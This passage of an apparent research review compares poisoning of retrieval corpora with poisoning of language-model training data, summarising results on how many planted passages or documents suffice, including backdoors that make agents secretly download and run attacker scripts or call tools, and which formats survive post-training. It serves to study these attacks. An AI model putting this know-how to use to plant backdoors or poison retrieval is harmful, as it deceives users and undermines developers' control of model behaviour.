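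Using each passage to target about five questions cut the number of passages from 500 to 100 with little loss in retrieval. But the attacker had the retriever's parameters, grouped similar questions, and wanted the same output for every question, such as a link to a malicious website. An attacker who wanted five different wrong answers would have to fit five false claims into one passage, and each claim would move the passage's embedding away from the other four questions.

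Sharing also works less well when the questions in a group have little in common or the group is large. When Geng and colleagues grouped the Natural Questions queries at random, the rate fell from 94.2% to 72.2%. On HotpotQA, a standard clustering method produced two large groups with 54 questions in total, and the two passages written for those groups reached only 53.7% of the questions.

### How sharing shrinks the margin

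Suppose m questions all have the same cosine c with one another. The embedding that serves them best lies in the middle of the group, and its cosine with each question is

s = √((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

| Questions sharing one passage | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

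These are upper limits because a real passage also has to contain the attacker's claim, and because there may be no text whose embedding falls exactly in the middle.

The threshold of 0.74 in the earlier worked example leaves a margin of up to 0.26 for a passage written for one question, but at most 0.035 for a passage shared by five questions with c = 0.5. Under the normal model of off-topic growth, with the same assumed spread of 0.05, the smaller margin would disappear once the corpus grew from 100,000 passages to about two million. If the five questions were less alike, with c = 0.3, the passage would miss the threshold from the start.

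The same reasoning applies to questions the attacker has not seen. A passage that matches one question perfectly might have a cosine of only 0.7 with another. The retriever would then return the passage for the second question in a corpus where the threshold is 0.65, but not in one where it is 0.74, so the attacker's success depends on what else the corpus contains.

In Koilakos and colleagues' protein-design system, 1,500 planted records that were not written for any particular request were much less effective than a single record written for the request. At least one of the 1,500 reached the top 16 for only 14% of requests that followed a template and 60% of those in free text.

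### When the user rewords the question

The attacker's uncertainty is mildest when only the wording of the question is unknown. A reworded question has the same meaning, so its embedding usually stays close to the original's, and a poisoned passage that outscored its competitors by a large margin can still be retrieved. PoisonedRAG's passages still filled most of the top five after GPT-4 reworded the target questions.

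Shared passages have less margin, but Geng and colleagues found that rewording sharply reduced their retrieval rate only on MS-MARCO, from 84.4% to 68.8%. The rate fell from 94.2% to 90.0% on Natural Questions and by less than a percentage point on the large Wikipedia corpus, and it rose slightly on HotpotQA.

Rewording can matter more where the threshold is high, as it was for the templated protein requests. A record that paraphrased such a request reached the top 16 21% of the time, compared with 58% for one that matched its wording. Koilakos and colleagues tested the paraphrases on only some of the requests.

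Sung and colleagues measured how much of a question's wording an attacker needs to know. For each of 162 long questions from SciFact, they planted five documents using only some of the question's words, picked at random. A planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions with two words, about 20% of those that counted, and for 89.5% with four. But SciFact is a small corpus. As a corpus grows, these rates would probably fall faster than those for documents containing the whole question, because a partial match has less margin than a full one.

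### From one known question to any question

Attacks on unknown questions are older than PoisonedRAG. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) sorted a set of training questions into groups and tuned one 50-token passage to each group. They then counted how many other questions had a planted passage in their top 20 results. With Contriever, ten passages reached 98.1% of test questions on Natural Questions and 92.2% on MS-MARCO. Retrievers trained on labelled question-passage pairs were much harder to attack. For one version of Karpukhin and colleagues' system, ten passages reached 3.8% of the Natural Questions test set and 50 reached 18.8%. With 500 passages, the rate was at least 50% for every retriever they tested.

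Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the experiment and largely confirmed its results. The biggest discrepancy was for a version of Contriever trained on MS-MARCO, where one passage reached 48.4% of Natural Questions queries in the replication but 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect that the original figure is a typing error. On Dragon+, a newer retriever, 50 passages reached 19.6%. Passages tuned to one retriever almost never worked on another.

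Contriever's weakness comes from its use of the dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the length of the passage's embedding. On ArguAna, the planted passages that Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas tuned to Contriever had an average embedding length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine of 0.16 outscores an ordinary one with a cosine of 0.8. On Dragon+, the planted passages' embeddings were only 8% longer than those of ordinary passages.

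This exception fits the account based on margins, because passages that long have a large margin on almost every question. When Zhong and colleagues moved 50 Contriever passages tuned on Natural Questions into other corpora, the two smallest corpora had the lowest rates, 69.6% on ArguAna and 76.1% on SciDocs. The rate was 100% on HotpotQA, which has 5.2 million passages. Results on Contriever alone therefore make attacks on unknown questions look much easier, and less sensitive to corpus size, than they are on most other retrievers.

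Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers on the 8.8 million passages of MS-MARCO and varied what the attacker knew. The attacker always had the retriever's parameters.

| What the attacker knows | Planted passages | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| Sample questions about one concept, such as Harry Potter | 10 | More than half on six of the nine |
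| 25,000 varied search questions | 100 | 5% to 20% on most |

The lower two rows include only questions the attacker had not seen. As the questions become more varied, their embeddings spread over a larger region, and the attacker needs more passages to cover it. A single passage aimed at all kinds of questions reached the top ten for none of them.

The middle row also gives some evidence that corpus size matters. At least one of the same ten planted passages ranked in the top 100 for almost every unseen question about the concept, on every retriever. A passage that ranks 60th in the full corpus would rank about sixth against a random tenth of it. So with a corpus of 880,000 passages instead of 8.8 million, the attack would probably have reached the top ten for most of these questions on all nine retrievers.

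An attack on a whole concept can still succeed when the corpus contains many legitimate passages about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted an invented phone brand in the same corpus after adding 200 passages that advertised its competitors. Ten tuned passages put the brand in the top ten for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone, about the same as the iPhone, while ten untuned copies of the same advertisement never reached the top ten. They used E5, one of the easier retrievers to attack. Newer encoders don't remove the problem. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested a similar attack on retrievers built from large language models and found that success on unseen questions varied widely with the retriever, the dataset and the number of planted documents.

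Some studies give the attacker no questions and set the budget as a percentage of the corpus. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, divided each corpus into groups of similar documents and planted one document per group. Success generally rose with the planted percentage. This doesn't show that an attacker must plant in proportion to corpus size, because the researchers chose the percentages to make corpora of different sizes comparable.

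### Unseen questions in a growing corpus

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that corpus size can matter. The study enlarged the corpus while keeping the topics fixed. It planted 40 or 60 documents per topic and tested them on 5,000 questions about the topic that the attacker had not seen. It compared its own method with PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier attack aimed at whole topics. The table gives the share of unseen questions that retrieved a planted document. For corpora of 500,000 documents or more, all figures are for 40 planted documents per topic and the top five retrieved documents.

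| Documents in the corpus | PoisonedRAG | Topic-FlipRAG | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.8% | 93.7% | – |
| 100,000 | 9.6% | – | – |
| 500,000 | 5.6% | 9.2% | 88.7% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 4.3% | 78.1% |
| 2 million | 0.4% | 1.8% | 72.5% |

PoisonedRAG's documents had a retrieval rate of 100% for the questions they were written to target. For other questions on the same topic, the rate fell by 81 percentage points when the corpus grew tenfold. The rate for Qian's passages, each written for one known question, fell by 12 points when the corpus grew 210-fold.

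The high rates at 10,000 documents are probably due to weak competition. If the small corpora were random samples of Wikipedia, the smallest would have held very few pages on any one topic, so 40 planted documents could easily be among the closest matches for a question they were not written for. Each tenfold increase in corpus size would then also multiply the number of real pages on the topic by about ten, and those pages raise the threshold far more than unrelated ones do.

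Chen and colleagues designed their own attack to cover a topic's varied questions. It held up much better, but its retrieval rate still fell 16 points when the corpus grew from 500,000 documents to two million. The share of answers that promoted the attacker's chosen product or service fell from 41.3% to 29.5%. Planting 60 documents instead of 40 raised the retrieval rate in the largest corpus only to 74.0%, which recovered less than a tenth of the loss.

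The loss also depended on what the new documents were about. Chen and colleagues also grew three specialist corpora fourfold. Retrieval fell by 23 points in a collection of medical abstracts, by 10 in company filings and by 5 in texts from an environmental agency. With real users' questions on the Wikipedia corpora, retrieval fell from 81.3% to 59.2%.

The exact retrieval rates for the two older attacks are uncertain. The rates given here for 500,000 documents and above come from runs in which Llama 3.1 wrote the answers. The paper lists higher rates when Qwen3 wrote them, such as 17.0% instead of 9.2% for Topic-FlipRAG at 500,000 documents, although the answering model should not affect retrieval. Both rates are still far below the 93.7% at 10,000 documents.

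### Indexes that search only part of the corpus

Part of the decline comes from the approximate nearest-neighbour indexes that many operators use to avoid scoring every passage. One common type, offered by Elasticsearch and Amazon's OpenSearch Service, is the hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW. At 500,000 documents, Chen and colleagues measured an average query time of 70.5 milliseconds for exact search and 0.7 milliseconds for HNSW.

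HNSW links each passage to a limited number of others, most of them nearby in the embedding space. A few passages also appear in sparser upper layers, whose links cover longer distances. The search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to linked passages that score higher for the question, dropping down a layer when it finds none. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far, follows their links to find better ones, and returns the top k.

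The software scores only the passages that the search reaches. A planted passage can therefore score above the threshold and still stay out of the results if the search ends before a link leads to it. Conversely, if the search misses one of the k best clean passages, a planted passage that scores slightly below the true threshold can take its place.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the misses outweighed any such gains. On questions the attacker knew, Topic-FlipRAG's retrieval rate was 8.6 points lower with HNSW than with exact search at 500,000 documents, and 17.4 points lower at one million. They found the same tendency on unseen questions.

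All the figures in the table of growing corpora come from HNSW searches, so they reflect both a higher threshold for retrieval and passages that the search missed. The higher threshold probably explains most of the fall. If Topic-FlipRAG's rate on unseen questions at 500,000 documents was also 8.6 points too low, exact search would have given about 18%, still far below the 93.7% at 10,000. For Chen and colleagues' own attack, lengthening the index's candidate list made little difference in the largest corpus. With 60 planted documents, doubling the list from 128 to 256 raised retrieval only from 73.8% to 74.1%.

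Approximate search seems to be a smaller obstacle when the attacker knows the question. PoisonedRAG reached 100% on its own target questions, also with HNSW search. This is probably because the search moves toward the passages closest to the question, and a passage that repeats the question is very close to it.

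## Poisoning training data with a near-constant number of documents

An attacker can also plant text in the data that developers use to train a language model, which changes the model itself. Most studies of such attacks are about backdoors, where the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed barely depends on how much clean text is in the training data. This resembles the result for retrieval but has a different cause.

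Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller, curated sets of examples to turn the model into an assistant. Outsiders can add text to the pretraining data more easily, because anyone can publish a web page.

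### The fixed-share assumption

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker poison 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They considered this realistic because Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the pretraining data for the open model OLMo, and an attacker could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia, enough to poison up to 0.27% of the data.

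They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and tested four attacks. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt, which may be confidential, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and planted false beliefs, such as that California is larger than Texas. After post-training, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

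All these models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so lowering the poisoned share also lowered the number of poisoned documents, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered. The difference is important for large models because developers usually train them on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of the data would need 20 times as many documents for a model 20 times larger.

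### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed as the models and their training data grew. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

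For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

To test the backdoor, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

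Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The table shows how small a share of the Chinchilla-optimal amount of training text they made up. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed to keep that share constant.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
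| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Because the team tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, the threshold is uncertain. If the number needed had risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, 100 documents would still have failed for every model and 250 would have worked for every model. The training curves are better evidence against such a rise, because models of different sizes developed the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. The curves overlapped most closely in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

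Most of the comparison also varies model size and clean data together, because the larger models were trained on more clean data. More clean data could weaken the backdoor while a larger model strengthens it, so the two effects could roughly cancel. Only the runs on half and double the usual amount of text vary the data alone, and they cover a fourfold range.

Measured by the number of poisoned tokens, the result fits the earlier study quite well. The gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues worked with a million poisoned tokens (0.001% of 100 billion) but was not clearly effective with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents), which is inside that range. The agreement is only rough because the documents and training differed.

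An attacker would have to publish more than 250 documents to get 250 into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who post text through public discussion features on other people's websites. It presents a method for estimating how much of that text survives web crawling and the developer's filters. If one post in a thousand survived, for example, the attacker would need about 250,000 posts.

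### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, so Souly and colleagues also trained a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family with published snapshots from throughout pretraining. They continued training from the halfway snapshot on data in which 0.1% to 5% of the samples were poisoned. The backdoor was similarly successful at different percentages once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples.

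They then poisoned three model snapshots, taken about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through pretraining. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches of only poisoned samples, so the amount of clean text a model had already trained on made little difference.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model on a small set of examples. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested. This evidence is cleaner than the pretraining result because the model stayed the same while the data grew a hundredfold.

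The team fitted an equation to the Llama runs, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four to the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate. The required number still grows, but very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so it's unsafe to extend this one to much larger datasets. Their fitted equation for the Pythia runs doesn't include dataset size.

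The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on the training settings than on the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. When the team raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one behaviour and one way of training.

The attack also worked best when the poisoned examples were randomly mixed with clean ones. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on the clean ones that followed eventually removed the backdoor.

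### Why the number might stay constant

Researchers don't yet know why clean data dilutes these backdoors so little. Several of the proposed explanations could be true together.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, based on a batch of samples. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through a long training run, most fall in separate batches and produce about 250 adjustments towards the backdoor, however much clean text is added.

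The tests with crowded batches support this idea. When each batch held more poisoned samples, the model had to see more of them in total before the attack worked. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples, so the four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples but gave only four steps. That is far fewer than 250, so the number of steps can't be the only factor either. A realistic attacker would have very few documents in any one batch.

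Counting steps doesn't explain why the clean steps in between fail to undo the poisoned ones. A possible reason is that the trigger is so rare that no clean document shows ordinary English following it. Clean documents train the model to continue ordinary English with more English, but a larger corpus of them still doesn't train it to do so after the trigger.

Clean training still erodes the backdoor somewhat, because the model uses the same weights for many contexts. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened slowly. In one test, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean training would lower it by a similar amount. Backdoors from three data mixtures had all reached nearly perfect success, but they then weakened at different speeds, and the researchers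 couldn't explain why.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor by showing the model when not to use it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number lists, whose requests included a different name or no name, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

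They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so those examples don't show which one goes with the German-speaking source. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name links the effect to the name. But the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. Clean data can therefore strengthen a backdoor as well as dilute it, but most web text has little in common with any one attacker's documents, so this mechanism probably doesn't make pretraining backdoors stronger as the corpus grows.

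Another hypothesis is that larger models learn from fewer examples. If so, a 13-billion-parameter model's greater ability to learn could offset the extra clean text in its training data. This can't explain the fine-tuning results, where model size was fixed, but it may partly explain why the number of poisoned documents needed in pretraining stayed nearly constant.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, a much simpler system that can be solved exactly. They asked how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts an input, when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron's features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows as 1/π^½. If the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger, it grows only as 1/π^¼.

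If the dataset grew 20 times larger while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed, the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times stronger in the first case and 2.1 times stronger in the second. Learning features therefore makes dilution much less effective, but the poisoned share still matters in this model. The theory explains why attacks might get harder only slowly as the dataset grows, but not why the difficulty stayed nearly flat in the language models.

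### Harder behaviours need more documents

Souly and colleagues left open whether complex behaviours need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

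Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the 100-billion-token corpus. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. After all post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts, and its rate on a single try was 50.9%. The 32-try figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. All three models were trained on the same corpus, so the results support the idea that larger models pick up such backdoors more easily.

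However, that share amounts to about 500,000 documents. Smaller numbers of documents were much less effective, as the table shows for a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. The figures are again the share of prompts that produced at least one malicious command in 32 tries. A dash means the researchers reported no such run.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
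|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents produced no malicious commands at any of the three sizes. Document length explains part of the contrast with Souly and colleagues, since these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A similar amount of poisoned text was enough to make models produce gibberish but almost useless for making them run a script after full post-training.

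The results in the table don't establish whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour. The result with 50,000 poisoned documents fell from 20.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.8% at 4 billion, as one would expect if the share mattered. But each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at a 0.1% share ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so random variation could account for much of the drop.

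The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. Some were conversations in which an agent encountered the trigger and ran the command, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger at 0.1%, the prose documents gave the 92.7% result and the conversations gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model a belief it can act on in many formats, while conversations teach it to imitate a response, which later training overwrites more easily.

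*SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. Grouping the runs by poisoned share showed no steady trend. This supports the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed was well above the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5-turbo needed to switch languages.

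### Whether backdoors survive post-training

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters to users only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues tested this in a small simulation, not a realistic pipeline, by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the language-switching backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and about 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo.

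Clean preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to teach a model which to give, has deactivated some backdoors but not others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned refusal examples were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training in the next stage deactivated it. In the agent experiments, the same type of training barely changed the 4-billion-parameter model's rate, which fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues also survived preference training.

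These results may differ because post-training mostly removes behaviours that it directly trains against. Safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, and the simulated alignment contained many English answers to German questions. Neither does much to train against gibberish after a strange phrase or a download command in a certain folder. This explanation fits the cases above, but they weren't designed to test it, and they also differ in model, trigger and amount of poison.

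### When the share of the data matters

Studies of how models memorise text have found clear dilution. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 and 500 billion tokens, repeating individual texts up to 256 times. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set memorised nearly all types of text less well than one trained on the smaller set, even though both had seen each text equally often. When the researchers inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, a smaller model had forgotten them by the end.

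Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise a text after fewer repetitions. Dilution and model size therefore have opposite effects on memorisation, as they may have had on backdoors in the 72-model experiment. The two studies also measured different things. Wei and colleagues looked for gradual changes in how well a model recalled many separate texts, whereas a backdoor can weaken considerably and still pass a success threshold. Dilution could therefore have an effect in both studies but be detectable in only one.

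The balance between model size and data may not hold for commercial models. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and about 40 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Such a model is trained on far more clean text without the larger size that might compensate for it. The 250 poisoned documents would make up about 0.000003% of those 15 trillion tokens, and no published pretraining run has tested poisoning at close to that rate.

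Share of the training data has an even sharper effect when a small model has to learn many facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25% of the data or less, the model learned almost none of the facts. Above 30%, it began to learn them steadily.

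More repetition did not make up for the low share. At 20%, the researchers trained the model 16 times longer, until it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero. The number of exposures alone therefore did not determine what the model learned.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. A model that can't store everything does best by storing what most improves its predictions across the whole mixture. When biographies are rare, learning patterns in web text improves those predictions more, so the model uses its capacity for that. The share of biographies at which the model begins to learn them falls as models get larger. Training on fewer people, each appearing more often, also increased the total number of facts the model learned.

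A gibberish backdoor probably avoids this limit because it is a single rule that applies to every poisoned document. The biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts, and learning one did not help the model learn another. An attacker who wanted to plant thousands of unrelated false facts might face a similar limit, especially in a small model.

Planting even one false fact may depend on the share of poisoned text for another reason, because clean text can contradict the fact. Ordinary web pages don't show what should follow a secret trigger, but many give the area of Texas, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of those correct statements. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses a design suited to this problem, continuing a model's training on true and false versions of the same facts and varying the false share from 10% to 100%.

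In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the number of poisoned samples still mattered most when an attacker planted false headlines through user feedback that developers train on. With 100 poisoned samples and 10,000 clean examples, the attack succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. But the clean examples were ordinary feedback, so they diluted the false headlines without necessarily correcting them. Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, and tried lower shares only for attacks that make a model produce gibberish. To find out whether a near-constant number is enough for a false fact, researchers would have to keep the number of false documents fixed while adding true statements about the same subject to the corpus.

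## Why the two costs stay flat for different reasons

The finding that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their rate, holds fairly well in both settings, but for different reasons. The two results are easy to confuse, and the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) covers both in a single passage on data poisoning, which opens with that finding.

A retriever ranks passages when someone asks a question, and a clean passage that scores below the threshold has no effect on the answer. This follows from the algorithm, so if an experiment found such passages pushing out a planted one, the likely cause would be a software bug.

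Training has no cut-off like the one in retrieval. Every document, clean or poisoned, slightly changes the same weights, so enough clean text could have overwhelmed the effect of 250 poisoned documents. In experiments so far it hardly did, and researchers have no settled explanation. No theorem guarantees that the same documents would still work in a training run a hundred times larger.

Seddik and Seddik offer their single-neuron theory as a mechanism for the near-constant count of poisoned examples, but it cannot explain why that count stays constant. Their equations treat the supply of training examples as unlimited and include only the poisoned share, not the number of poisoned examples. Seddik and Seddik leave training on a finite dataset to future work.

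### The two attacks side by side

In training, the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on what the model has to learn. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning instruction-tuned models, tests whether ten poisoned examples can teach a model to produce a whole category of output. Ten examples containing seven different years were enough for models to produce 39 different years on average. Ten examples worked much less well for people's names, which are far more numerous and varied. Long target outputs were also harder to plant than short ones.

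| | Poisoned retrieval | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Typical count | One to five passages | About 250 documents for gibberish, far more for running a script |
| What the count buys | A wrong answer to one question and its rewordings | One behaviour, on any prompt that contains the trigger |
| What raises it | Close clean passages, several correct passages that agree, voting over passages | A complex, long or varied behaviour, a low learning rate, post-training that works against the behaviour |
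| When the poison acts | When someone asks the question | During training, with effects that appear when the trigger does |
| How to remove it | Delete the passage | Retrain without the documents, or train further and test whether the backdoor has gone |
| Evidence for a flat cost | A proof for passages below the threshold, plus one large scaling test and several smaller ones | 72 pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters, plus fine-tuning tests, without an agreed explanation |

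The counts in the first row aren't directly comparable because the two attacks have different effects. At five passages per question, 250 passages would change the answers to about 50 questions, and ordinary users would see the changed answers whenever they asked those questions. A gibberish backdoor works on every prompt with the trigger, but if the trigger is a rare string, few people besides the attacker will ever type it.

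### Three ways of adding clean data

Adding different kinds of clean data distinguishes the two mechanisms more clearly than comparing totals does. The table shows which answers researchers have measured and which are inferences.

| Clean data added | Effect on poisoned retrieval | Effect on poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more, unrelated | None from passages below the threshold (proved), a small loss from the rest (measured) | Little effect on simple backdoors (measured, mainly in fine-tuning) |
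| Ten times more, on the same subject | The threshold rises and the attack weakens (measured) | Can strengthen a backdoor (measured in fine-tuning, unknown in pretraining) |
| Data that contradicts the poison | The attack weakens sharply (measured) | Weakens a backdoor if the data contains the trigger (measured, with a confound), and probably weakens a false fact (inferred) |

In retrieval, a few unrelated passages score above the threshold by chance. These may have caused much of the slow decline in Qian's scaling test, although some of the passages added in that test were probably on-topic.

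For training, the best evidence is the fine-tuning test in which Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset a hundredfold. Each dataset contained poisoned examples, harmless instruction data, and harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. They always used as many of these refusals as poisoned examples, so for a given amount of poison only the harmless data grew. The test therefore shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens this backdoor, but they didn't test whether a hundred times more refusals would.

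This may have a limit. Clarke and colleagues found that, at very low poisoned shares, more clean data weakened their German-speaking backdoor once a training batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor still worked even though most batches must have held no poisoned examples, and nobody has explained the difference.

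In the model with 20 related passages, increasing that number to 200 would raise the retrieval threshold from about 0.68 to 0.75, more than twice the rise from a tenfold increase in unrelated text. The loss of top-ten places in the Wyoming transport corpus as it grew is consistent with this larger effect.

For a backdoor, the closest equivalent is clean data for the same task without the trigger, and adding it can strengthen the backdoor instead of weakening it. Clarke and colleagues showed this in a small image classifier as well as in language models. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier then read 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits as 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%. The same number of extra pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

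Their regression model gives a formula for the share of the hidden trait that a model shows when the trigger appears:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples leaves L at 0.03 if their task is unrelated to the poisoned one (q = 0), but raises it to 0.69 if the tasks are only slightly similar (q = 0.1) and to 0.76 if they are the same (q = 1).

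The formula reproduces the shape of the results, but it doesn't explain, for instance, why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes works with no clean data. The experiments didn't cover pretraining or large models.

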